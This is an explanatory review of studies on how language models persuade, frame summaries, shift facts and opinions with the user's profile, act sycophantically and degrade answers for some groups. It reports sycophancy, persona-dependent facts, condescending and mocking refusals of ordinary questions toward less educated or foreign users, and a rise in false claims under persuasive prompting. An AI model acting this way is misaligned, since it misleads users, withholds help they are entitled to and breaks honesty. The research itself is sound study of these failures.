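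Even in paraphrases, the models generally used a wider range of content words than the original writers and repeated themselves less. When asked for stronger persuasion, they added comparatives and superlatives like "faster" and "worst". When asked for subtlety, they wrote "might" more often and relied on plain statements. Language models found the subtle persuasion harder to detect. Their F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 20% lower on average than for the human originals. Modzelewski and colleagues did not try to separate the style of machine persuasion from that of machine writing in general, so the models may use a varied vocabulary in everything they write.

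In a quality check, two annotators read 400 of the generated texts, and both accepted almost 98% as persuasive and in line with the instructions. When the texts also had to be faithful to the source's facts, the figure fell to 88%. Most of the failures were minor deviations, but three of the four instructions required the models to keep the meaning the same.

Findings on emotion and confidence are less consistent. Carrasco-Farré's null result comes from AFINN, which offsets positive words against negative ones, so an argument with ten joyful words and ten equally strong angry ones scores the same as one with no emotional words. The result is therefore compatible with *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), which reports that essays written with a model's help contain more emotional language. Those essays also contain more statistics and expert opinion, whereas people writing alone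 draw more on personal experience.

How confident models sound seems to depend on the task. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) reports that models wrote about COVID-19 with less certainty and less evidence than people did. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), models and paid human persuaders chatted with quiz takers and pushed them toward an assigned answer, right or wrong. The models seemed to express more conviction than the humans. There are reasons to hedge when explaining a health claim that don't apply when trying to win over a quiz taker.

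### Persuasive techniques in everyday answers

Most of those studies asked models to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked at what models do without that instruction. They turned each of 40 popular Reddit posts into a question. The posts came from four forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of puzzling things. One question asked why so many more people are now intolerant of gluten when humans have eaten bread for thousands of years. Language models played the user in 15 styles, such as arguing, venting or asking for facts, and five models answered. Half of the 6,000 conversations included an instruction to persuade.

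Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five, was also the annotator and labeled each answer with up to three techniques from a list of 40. The list includes "logical appeal" (step-by-step reasoning), "evidence-based persuasion" (statistics and other evidence), "framing" (presenting a situation in a particular light) and "reflective thinking" (questions that lead users to find their own reasons). It also includes encouragement, emotional appeals, testimonials and threats.

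Of 7,657 answers given without an instruction to persuade, all but three contained at least one technique. Among 372 top-voted Reddit comments on the same posts, 63% did. The table gives rates for three techniques, some of them calculated from the differences that Poungpeth and colleagues report:

| Technique | Models, not told to persuade | Reddit users | Models told to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
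| Logical appeal | 69% | 23% | 77% |
| Framing | 34% | 5% | 53% |
| Reflective thinking | 21% | 3% | 4% |

Reddit users appealed to negative emotions about 10 percentage points more often than the models did. They also offered more testimony from people without expertise, and only they made threats.

The models' approach varied more with the topic than with the user's manner. In conversations about mental health, 53% of answers contained encouragement, compared with 20% overall. Users who argued and users who vented got broadly similar mixes of techniques. Among the models, Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward logic and evidence, GPT-5 toward framing, and Qwen3 toward positive emotion and affirmation.

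The near-100% figure depends on a very broad definition of persuasion. The annotation instructions, for example, count an explanation of how nicotine patches reduce cravings as a logical appeal. By that standard, almost any useful answer is persuasive. Poungpeth and colleagues caution that a message containing a technique isn't necessarily persuasive.

The comparison with people is also uncertain. Between them, two human annotators found only about 58% of the techniques that Gemini identified in the models' answers. On a looser accuracy measure, Gemini scored 98% on the models' answers but 73% on the Reddit comments, so some of the gap between models and people may reflect how accurately Gemini labelled each. Long answers also have more room for techniques than short comments.

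The effect of the instruction is probably more reliable, because it comes from comparing machine text with machine text. When told to convince the user that their answer was correct, the models used more framing and almost stopped asking questions that would make the user think. Laboratory studies of deliberate persuasion may therefore be a poor guide to how the same models behave in ordinary conversation.

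### Moral appeals in attacks on press releases

In *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems*, Kao, Panasyuk and colleagues (2025) collected 972 press releases from ten organizations, mostly US defense and intelligence agencies, and had three models write openly hostile persuasive text attacking each one. Every model used each of 23 techniques, including exaggeration, name calling, false dilemmas and "whataboutism", and wrote each attack both as a press statement and as a social media post, which makes 134,136 texts.

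The researchers used a dictionary to find words associated with five moral foundations and calculated each foundation's share:

| Model | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 32% | 12% | 26% | 26% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 | 42% | 8% | 20% | 27% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 31% | 9% | 32% | 24% | 3% |

All three models relied mainly on care, loyalty and authority, but the same instruction could produce quite different moral language. When using repetition, Gemma 2 drew 51% of its moral words from authority, while GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 drew about 30%. When exaggerating, Gemma 2 drew 62% from care, compared with 31% for GPT-4. An organization that wanted to attack an agency in the language of protection or group loyalty could partly do so by choosing a different model.

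These are shares of the moral words in a text, so they don't measure how much moral language each model used. Kao and colleagues also counted only words for virtues, so an attack that accused an agency of cheating or betrayal could be intensely moral and barely register. Carrasco-Farré counted words for both the virtues and the vices in each foundation.

Some of the emphasis on care and authority may also have come from the topic. Most of the press releases were about defense, and a dictionary counts "protect" the same way whether it appeals to compassion or describes a missile shield. The researchers give no matching figures for the original press releases or for human critics to compare against. The topic wouldn't explain the differences between models, since all three attacked the same press releases.

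### Writing for a personality type

Prompts that ask a model to tailor a message often let the model decide what to change. For example, in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) told GPT-4.5 to "tailor the tone, language, and message" of charity posts to readers of a given age, gender, religiosity and political leaning.

In *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) had GPT-4 write messages promoting a smartwatch and a flu vaccine to people high or low in openness to experience and in conscientiousness. The prompt described people high in openness as "open to new experiences and artistic" and people low in openness as "down-to-earth and traditional". Ten psychology graduate students correctly identified the intended personality of every message.

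GPT-4's smartwatch message for down-to-earth readers promised quick access to "health data, calls, and payments". Its message for open readers called the watch "a timepiece of art" and said much less about what it does. Given an instruction about personality, GPT-4 changed which qualities of the watch it stressed, which this report calls emphasis framing by audience. Xu and colleagues think the model treated the adjectives as cues for style and filled in stock phrases, without working out which benefits would matter to each kind of reader.

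They then added the watch's main functions to the prompt, so that both versions had to mention health monitoring, calls and mobile payment. Open readers now read about "completing a payment with a light touch at a café corner", while down-to-earth readers read about a convenient feature for everyday shopping. The style still differed, but both groups learned that the watch could make payments.

The researchers also asked Chinese adults which message in each pair they found more persuasive. In the first version, with 189 participants, personality detectably affected these preferences only for the vaccine messages about conscientiousness. After the researchers fixed the content, 219 other participants showed the expected pattern for nearly every pair, as did 210 more in a third study with new topics. But each comparison used a single pair of texts, so the particular wordings could partly explain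 the improvement.

Regardless of their personality, participants also tended to favor an extraverted style for a music festival, a warm and agreeable one for disaster relief, and a conscientious one for vaccination. Xu and colleagues call these shared preferences topic stereotypes. These preferences complicate claims about tailoring, since an extraverted festival advertisement can do well among extraverts just because it does well with everyone.

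### Framing and sentiment in summaries

A model can also introduce a frame when asked only to shorten a text. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) examined 15,499 one-sentence summaries by 27 systems of BBC articles. The human summary of one article said that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. One system instead described "a growing scandal" over "meat products that contain animals", which added a judgment and left out the kinds of meat that explained the concern.

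Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed, meaning that it presented the story through a recognizable interpretation. An expert labeled 320 summaries as a check, and agreed with the vote fairly well (a kappa of 0.62). The expert accepted 77.8% of the summaries that the models had called framed, and judged 16.3% of the others to be framed as well. Pastorino and Moosavi corrected their estimates accordingly:

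framing rate = 0.778 × share voted framed + 0.163 × share voted not framed

If the models called half of a system's summaries framed, its corrected rate would be 47%.

By this measure, human writers framed about 53% of political summaries and 31% of those on health and science. Nearly all the larger models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and Llama, exceeded the human rate on politics, and many exceeded it on health and science. Smaller models often had lower rates than people, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey a clear interpretation. Models with extra training on BBC summaries had rates 8 to 19 percentage points lower than the same models without it.

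The correction works only if the voting models make the same errors on human and machine summaries, but the expert checked only machine summaries. The comparison also can't show whether a system invented a frame or took it from the article, because it compares one summary with another.

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan et al., 2025) compared summaries with their sources. Four models, all small or old by current standards, summarized 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini classified each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the two labels differed in 21.86% of cases on average.

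| Summaries whose sentiment label changed | Amazon reviews | News interviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |

Most changes in sentiment were to or from neutral. In the news interviews, the models turned 7 to 9% of all cases from neutral to negative, and 9 to 13% from negative to neutral. In the reviews, they most often toned down praise. Reversals between positive and negative were rare, at no more than about 4% for any model on either set of texts.

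Some of the changes may not be errors. One reviewer called a tablet fun, light and sometimes very fast, but was returning it because of its storage and battery. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary kept most of the complaints and cut much of the praise, which changed the label from neutral to negative. The reviewer had also written "I am disappointed", so a shopper might think the summary got the verdict right.

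The classifier's errors can also create apparent changes. If it mislabeled one text in ten, with independent errors, nearly a fifth of faithful summaries would be counted as changed. Its errors on a source and its summary are probably related, which would lower that figure, but the reported rate still can't be read as the share of summaries that mislead. Alessa and colleagues assume that a change in sentiment affects readers' decisions and plan to test this on people.

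Telling Llama 3 8B to be unbiased and preserve the sentiment made little difference. Its rate of changes fell from 21.9% to 21.0% on news interviews and rose from 14.5% to 15.2% on reviews. Making negative words less likely lowered the rate on reviews to 13.6%, but the share of summaries that drew heavily on the beginning of the review rose from 7% to 18%.

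## Text audits: whether the facts change with the reader

If a chatbot has stored information from an earlier conversation that a resident drives to work, it may give them different facts about the Mill Street bus lane than it gives a neighbor who takes the bus. Neither is likely to notice, because each sees only their own answer. Researchers look for such differences with audits, in which they ask a model the same question many times, change only the information it has about the person asking, and compare the answers.

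### How to score consistency

An auditor writes a set of user profiles, often called personas, and puts one of them in front of the question each time. The auditor then lists the factual claims in every answer and measures how far each pair of answers overlaps. One common measure is Jaccard similarity:

Jaccard similarity = claims in both answers / claims in at least one answer

Another is cosine similarity, which treats each answer as a list of numbers (a vector) and measures how closely two lists point in the same direction:

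cosine similarity = (u · v) / (length of u × length of v)

Suppose three residents each ask for three facts about the bus lane. A 1 means that the answer included the fact.

| Resident | Trial result | Cost | Parking loss | Buses late now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shop owner | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bus passenger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The driver's and passenger's answers share two of the four facts they contain between them, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.5. For the cosine, u · v is 2 and each list has a length of √3, which gives 2/3, or 0.67. The shop owner's answer contains the same facts as the driver's, so that pair scores 1 on both measures, and the shop owner and passenger score the same as the driver and passenger. Averaged over the three pairs, the model scores 0.67 by Jaccard and 0.78 by cosine. These averages differ even though they describe the same three answers,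 so a score is mainly useful for comparison with others on the same measure.

Models also vary their answers when nothing about the user has changed, so the auditor needs a control, such as asking the driver's question twenty times with the driver's profile. If those twenty answers also have an average Jaccard similarity of 0.67, the auditor has found no sign that the profile affects the answers. If they average 0.95, the profile probably does affect them.

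These comparisons don't measure whether the answers are true. The answers in the table disagree, yet every fact in them is correct. If the model had told all three residents that the lane would remove 10 parking spaces, when the correct number is 40, the answers would have been more consistent but wrong about parking.

### ConsistencyAI

Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran a large audit of this kind, *ConsistencyAI*. In November 2025 they asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, such as gun control, vaccine safety and the US trade deficit. They asked about each topic 100 times, with synthetic personas that reflect the makeup of the US population. They then used Sentence-BERT, a program that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, to turn each answer into a vector. The consistency score was the average cosine similarity between these vectors, so it compared whole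 answers rather than individual claims.

The average consistency score was 0.856. Grok-4 scored highest, at 0.914, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored much lower than any other model, at 0.672. Newer and larger models weren't reliably more consistent. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, scored 0.873, while the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.832. Among the topics, the trade deficit had the highest average (0.925) and US housing costs the lowest (0.821). Banyas and colleagues suggest this is because the government publishes standard monthly trade figures, whereas a model can describe housing costs with many different indicators. Political controversy didn't predict consistency well, since crime rates among illegal immigrants were the second most consistent topic.

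A score of 0.856 doesn't mean that 86% of the facts matched. Sentence vectors also respond to style, so the score can fall even when the facts are the same. It can also stay high when a fact changes, because two sentences that differ only in a number can have almost identical vectors. Failed queries can also affect the score. Mistral Medium 3.1 had the lowest score on any topic, 0.488 on the causes of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, but 48 of its queries on that topic returned errors.

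The control used a single persona and a single topic, the health effects of genetically modified food. Twenty of the 25 models gave less similar answers across personas than across repeated runs with the one persona. The researchers also calculated Jaccard similarity for the organizations and other named entities in the answers. Only 14 of the 25 models had less overlap across personas, which is close to the half expected by chance. Banyas and colleagues conclude that personas mostly shift emphasis and leave a stable core of entities. But with only one control topic, the study can't separate how much of the low score for housing costs came from the personas and how much from variation between repeated answers to that question.

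Banyas and colleagues say their method can't verify facts. They argue that consistency is worth measuring separately because selective use of true facts can mislead readers.

### Which differences matter

A similarity score can tell an auditor which answers to read. The auditor can then judge the differences by the standard of factual fidelity, as in these examples:

| What differs | Bus lane example | Effect on fidelity |
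|---|---|---|
| Reading level | "The share of late buses fell by half" or "Half as many buses were late" | None |
| Illustration | A commuter's morning or a shopper's afternoon | None, if both are accurate |
| Order | Cost first or punctuality first | None, though the emphasis changes |
| Selection | Only drivers hear about parking | Depends on whether the missing fact matters to the others |
| Caveats | Only one reader learns that the trial took place in summer | One version fails |
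| Claims | 40 parking spaces or 10 | At least one version is false |

The selection of facts is the hardest part of the audit to judge. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) defines two selection problems in its instructions for an AI judge. Cherry-picking means presenting only facts that support one narrative and omitting "readily available contradictory information". Omission of explanatory context means leaving out background that a reader needs to understand an event. The judge compares answers about left-wing and right-wing topics, but the definitions also work for comparing answers to two different users.

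Some of the variation in ConsistencyAI looks harmless by these standards. When asked whether the US-Mexico border was secure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave users under 21 simpler answers, one of which compared border documents to a library card. Qwen3-Max began some answers with border enforcement and others with the border's length. Users whose answers began with enforcement had an average age of 39, while those whose answers began with length had an average age of 21 and included more women. Banyas and colleagues infer that the model associates age and sex with political views on the border. But Qwen3-Max may just have given younger people a more basic introduction, since stating the border's length hardly favors either side.

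The example from the Israeli-Palestinian conflict is more troubling. One Qwen3 answer emphasized that Arab leaders had rejected the UN partition plan, while another emphasized that Jewish and Arab nationalists both wanted self-determination in the same territory. Both statements are accurate, but a reader who sees only the first is likely to form a different idea of who was responsible.

Stating a party affiliation can change most of an answer's content. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) quotes two answers about healthcare as a political issue. One listed disputes over the Affordable Care Act, drug prices, pre-existing conditions and Medicaid. The other, given after the user said "I am a Republican", covered Republican priorities, including health savings accounts, interstate insurance sales and limits on lawsuits. A Republican might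 find the second answer more useful, but would learn less from it about what the other party wants.

A user doesn't have to name a party to get different answers from ChatGPT. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters were enough. The researchers didn't check the facts or open the links in those answers, so some of the differences could be invented facts and others fair selections of true ones.

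*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) comes closer to showing that the claims themselves change. It tested two models on politicized factual questions, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent and intense, where "yes" was classed as liberal and "no" as conservative. Both models gave liberal answers more often to Hispanic, female and non-binary users than to white or male users. They gave conservative answers more often to older users, and more often to Black users than to white users. Factual questions like the climate one have a correct answer, so any shift means that some groups get the wrong answer more often. Older users were also less likely to get advice to see a doctor for the same symptoms.

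The opinions a model gives change with the reader more easily than the facts it gives. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on contentious policies in the United States, Britain and Australia. Changing only politically loaded words, such as "illegal immigrants" to "undocumented migrants", reversed the side the model took in 16.9% of paired questions for models with downloadable weights and 4.2% for closed models. When a profile stated the user's ideology, the models moved toward it, and ideology had a much larger effect than race, gender, age or education. These results concern the position a model takes, so two users could get opposite recommendations on immigration but the same figures.

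### When a model agrees with the user

Sycophancy audits test whether a model changes its verdict to suit the user. Two studies from 2026 seem to have conflicting results on whether personal information makes this worse.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks, making an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten stories of everyday conflict from a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the person telling the story was in the wrong. Each story ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's whole conversation history, or with a memory profile summarizing what that history revealed about the student.

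| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full history (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models about 1,000 exam questions in law and philosophy, adding "I strongly believe the answer is" and a wrong option. This lowered accuracy by an average of 14 percentage points in philosophy and 15 in law. When a persona was also added, the drops were 15 and 16 points. For most models, the persona did not detectably change how often they accepted the wrong answer, though Mistral Small accepted it less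 often in law (57% of the time with the persona, 68% without).

Personas did make the same models' advice warmer. An AI judge compared pairs of answers, one written with a persona and one without. It picked the personalized answer as more emotionally validating in about 65% of pairs and as more tentative in about 69%, where 50% would mean no difference.

Differences between the tasks explain part of the conflict. A model that may reply only with the letter of an exam answer can't soften its reply, and the phrase "I strongly believe" already puts a lot of pressure on the model before any persona is added. But Kelley and Riedl also used stories from the same Reddit forum as Jain and colleagues. On those stories, personas made the answers warmer without changing how much they blamed the user, so the distinction between facts and advice can't fully explain the conflict.

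The prompts and measures also differed. Jain and colleagues included an instruction to personalize with the memory profiles, and they suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information about the user. Kelley and Riedl gave no such instruction. They also rewrote the Reddit stories in neutral language, which removed some of the user's plea for support. Kelley and Riedl's judge had to choose which of two answers assigned more blame even when both assigned the same amount, which pulls the result toward 50%.

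The most informative difference may be what the profile contained. Kelley and Riedl's personas combined randomly chosen traits, such as age, income and extraversion, which reveal little about what a person thinks about a point of law. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a relevant profile has a different effect in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They wrote 3,298 messages, each suited to a particular synthetic user and containing a claim that was false, contested or impossible to verify. They counted only inappropriate agreement, where a model validated or failed to challenge a claim that needed correction or qualification.

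Placing the matching user's profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The rate rose for every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics lowered the rate by 1.5 points. The profile's effect weakened when a long conversation separated it from the message. The researchers wrote the messages to fit the matching users, so the experiment shows how models respond to relevant profiles, but not how often real memories are that relevant.

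Jain and colleagues found something similar for politics. They had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explain a policy on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's history, and asked the student how closely each explanation matched their views. History alone made no significant difference. The match improved only when the model could accurately infer the student's politics, and then by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

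The effect of long context without personal information is less settled. In Jain and colleagues' advice test, unrelated synthetic conversations raised sycophancy by 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. The Llama result deserves caution because more than half of those conversations made the model produce gibberish and had to be excluded.

Personal information can also make a model more independent. When Kelley and Riedl asked models open-ended personal questions, personalization made the models less likely to accept the user's description of the problem, often because they used the persona's traits to suggest a different diagnosis. In debates, personas made models sound more open to the user's view. But over ten rounds of argument, a persona alone didn't make the one model they tested abandon its position more often, whereas objections based on the user's personal experiences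 did.

Models are also less likely to correct a mistaken belief when the user sounds certain of it. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, told small and medium-sized open models falsehoods such as "London is the capital of France" in 19 different ways. The models went along more often with commands ("Remember that..."), formal language and appeals to authority, and less often with phrases like "might be" or "my brother believes". Larger models and those trained to follow instructions were generally more resistant. Some of the compliance was reasonable, since sentences beginning with "Suppose" were also effective and a model that accepts a supposition is doing what the user asked.

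A common explanation for sycophancy is that people reward it when they rate answers during a model's training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of such ratings. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but in all three collections the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference was for agreeing with people who were right. On false moral or interpersonal claims, raters favored agreement by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, but disfavored it by 2.3 points in Community Alignment, which sampled raters from five countries. Human ratings may therefore contribute to sycophancy, but they don't show a general preference for flattery.

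### Useful options that disappear

An answer can be accurate, disagree with the user where it should, and still serve them badly because of what it leaves out. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this preference narrowing. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, they tested 13 models for it, for sycophantic bias, and for irrelevant personalization, where a model brings up the user's job or health when answering an unrelated question.

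To measure narrowing, the researchers combined 50 personas with 100 requests for advice and pooled the options that models suggested for each request, usually about 20. They then identified the ones that would be useful to each persona and calculated:

useful-item recall = useful options the model mentioned / all useful options

Recall is the share of options helpful to a particular person that the model mentions, so mentioning six out of twelve gives a recall of 50%. Adding a user profile cut recall from 87% to 34% for GPT-5.4, from 86% to 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 71% to 37% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The omissions varied with the user's gender, age and physical health. Because recall counts only options that suit the person, these drops mean the models left out relevant advice.

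A language model labeled which options were useful, and human checkers agreed with its labels about 84% of the time. That rate may be inflated because the checkers were reviewing the model's labels, and people may accept a plausible answer that they wouldn't have reached themselves. Still, the drops are so large that moderate labeling errors are unlikely to explain them.

By comparison, a profile did little damage to factual accuracy, lowering it by at most 4.3% on standard questions in mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. This agrees with Kelley and Riedl's exam results. A developer who checks only whether answers are correct could therefore miss most of the effects of personalization.

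The figures for sycophantic bias are harder to interpret because the judge scored how far an answer had drifted from a generic one toward the user's preference, which doesn't show whether the answer was wrong. When the researchers reversed a preference in the user's profile, 94.8% of responses switched to the opposite side. That is alarming for a factual question, but it is what a user would want from a restaurant recommendation.

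Wang and colleagues also had the models check, before answering, whether the personal information was necessary. On a scale where 100 means no irrelevant personal references, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 16 to 91. The check did much less to restore useful options. GPT-5.4 mini's recall of them rose only from 39% to 45%, compared with 87% when it had no information about the user. An answer can therefore omit useful options because of the reader's profile even when it no longer mentions the reader's circumstances.

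### Worse answers for some users

When questions have known answers, an audit can measure accuracy for each group directly. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the user. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and SciQ, which covers school science.

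On TruthfulQA, all three models were less accurate for users with little education and for non-native English speakers than when given no user biography. On SciQ the drops were smaller and less uniform, and GPT-4's weren't statistically significant. Users who were both less educated and non-native speakers generally fared worst. Being foreign mattered much less for highly educated users, and Claude did better for Chinese users with advanced education than with no biography.

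Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when given no user biography. In one refusal it said that a technical question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Many refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking, and some imitated broken English. Claude refused to answer some less educated users from Iran or Russia on topics including anatomy, women's health and nuclear power, although it answered the same questions correctly for other users.

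These models are now far out of date, and the biographies caricatured their subjects, which probably exaggerated the results. Few people introduce themselves with a paragraph about their schooling, but an assistant with memory can build up a similar description over months. Later models still refused to some extent. In ConsistencyAI, Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to give facts 58 times, mostly to children. There may be good reasons to tell a child less about abortion or violent crime, but they don't apply to an adult who left school early and has a question about anatomy.

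## Experiments on framing and tone

Experiments on people test whether such differences in wording and content matter to readers.

### Short messages from early models

Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, ran three experiments with 4,829 Americans in November and December 2022, using GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message. In the first two experiments, one group read a message written by a model, and another read one written by a member of the public who had been given the same instructions. The best human writer in the first experiment won $100. A third group read the message that a person had chosen as the most persuasive of five written by a model, and a control group read about an unrelated topic, such as the history of skiing.

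| Effect on support (points) | Model's message | Model's message, picked by a person | Human message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban in public places | 3.62 | 5.04 | 3.36 |
| Assault weapons ban | 1.81 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Four other policies | 3.15 | Not tested | Not tested |

The models and the human writers were about equally persuasive. In the second experiment, 94% of people who read a model's message thought a human had written it.

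When a model rather than a human had written a message, readers nevertheless rated its author as better informed (by 3.6 points on a 101-point scale), more logical (3.5), less angry (7.3) and less inclined to tell vivid stories (9.4). Text-analysis software also scored the models' language as much more analytical than the humans' (83 against 59), but found no significant difference in overall emotional tone, possibly because a single tone score misses the anger that readers noticed.

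None of these experiments varied tone at random, so they do not establish that the models persuaded people by being calm and logical. Bai and colleagues ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate step. By their estimate, the impression that the author used facts and evidence gave the models an advantage of about 0.4 points, and the impression of a dispassionate voice gave them about 0.3. The impression of originality gave the human writers an advantage of about 0.7 points. But participants rated the authors after reading the messages, and someone who has just been persuaded will probably call the author logical. Bai and colleagues warn that this kind of analysis is a poor way to identify causes.

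Early studies typically found that models were about as persuasive as ordinary people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons of models and humans, including two by Bai and colleagues, from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favor, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. An average difference of that size would be half a point on the bus lane scale, where the standard deviation was 25 points.

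About 76% of the variation in the results behind this average reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Hölbling and colleagues could explain most of those differences by the model, the topic and whether the model held a conversation or wrote a single message. But their analysis estimated six coefficients from 12 data points, and they acknowledge that such an analysis may fit noise in the data. One coefficient implied that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models when other things were equal. Their search ended in May 2025, and more than half of the comparisons involved single messages, so the result provides little evidence about conversations with newer models.

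### Eight strategies in 77,000 conversations

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues assigned persuasive strategies at random, which the earlier studies had not done. Across three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political stances. Each participant rated their agreement with the stance from 0 to 100, exchanged 2 to 10 turns with a model arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

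For each conversation, the researchers randomly chose one of eight strategies to describe in the model's prompt. The strategies included storytelling, moral reframing, deep canvassing (listening without judging and exchanging personal experiences) and information (concentrating on facts and evidence). The researchers compared these with a basic prompt that said only "Be as persuasive as you can".

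The information prompt changed opinions by 10.60 points, and the basic prompt, which gave the model no advice, changed them by 8.34. The next-best strategy after the information prompt beat the basic prompt by 1.37 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, which both come from well-known lines of research on persuasion, did significantly worse than the basic prompt.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared several other ways to make a model more persuasive:

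- **Conversation.** A 200-word message by GPT-4o changed opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it by about 3 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message was worth 6.9 points and the conversation 3.6 more.
- **Size.** Using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training went with a gain of 1.59 points.
- **Later training.** Two versions of GPT-4o, probably of equal size, differed by 3.50 points because the developer had trained them differently afterwards.
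- **Personalization.** Using data about the participant added 0.43 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, to a baseline of 8.5. No method of personalizing added more than 1 point.

Telling the model to use information thus raised persuasion by about five times as much as telling it about the reader. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

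Some of the persuasion lasted. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

### Information density

Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations to find out why the information prompt did so well. GPT-4o did most of the counting, and in a validation test its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. The information prompt produced the most claims. With it, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts.

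Strategies that produced more claims were also more persuasive. The best-fit line through the strategies' averages rose by 0.30 points per additional claim (interval 0.23 to 0.38). At that rate, seven or eight extra claims would account for the information prompt's advantage over the basic prompt. Across all conditions, information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

The evidence that more claims make text more persuasive is weaker than the evidence that the information prompt does. The researchers randomly assigned the prompts, so they can conclude that the information prompt increased persuasion, but they did not randomly assign the number of claims. A prompt that raises the number of claims may also make the text longer, more specific or more confident, and any of these could have changed people's minds. The correlation between density and persuasion across strategies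 was 0.77, but with so few strategies its interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99.

Another part of the study suggests that density was only part of the explanation. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would be most persuasive, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest score. For the open models, this made conversations 2.32 points more persuasive and added 1.15 claims. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The chosen replies must have differed from the others in some other way, or their claims must have been unusually good.

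### False claims as a by-product

Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to score the accuracy of each checkable claim from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% did.

The information prompt, which was the most persuasive, lowered the share of accurate claims. With it, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The information prompt also produced many more claims, so the number of false claims rose faster than their percentage. GPT-4o made more than nine false claims per conversation with this prompt, compared with at most about two under other prompts.

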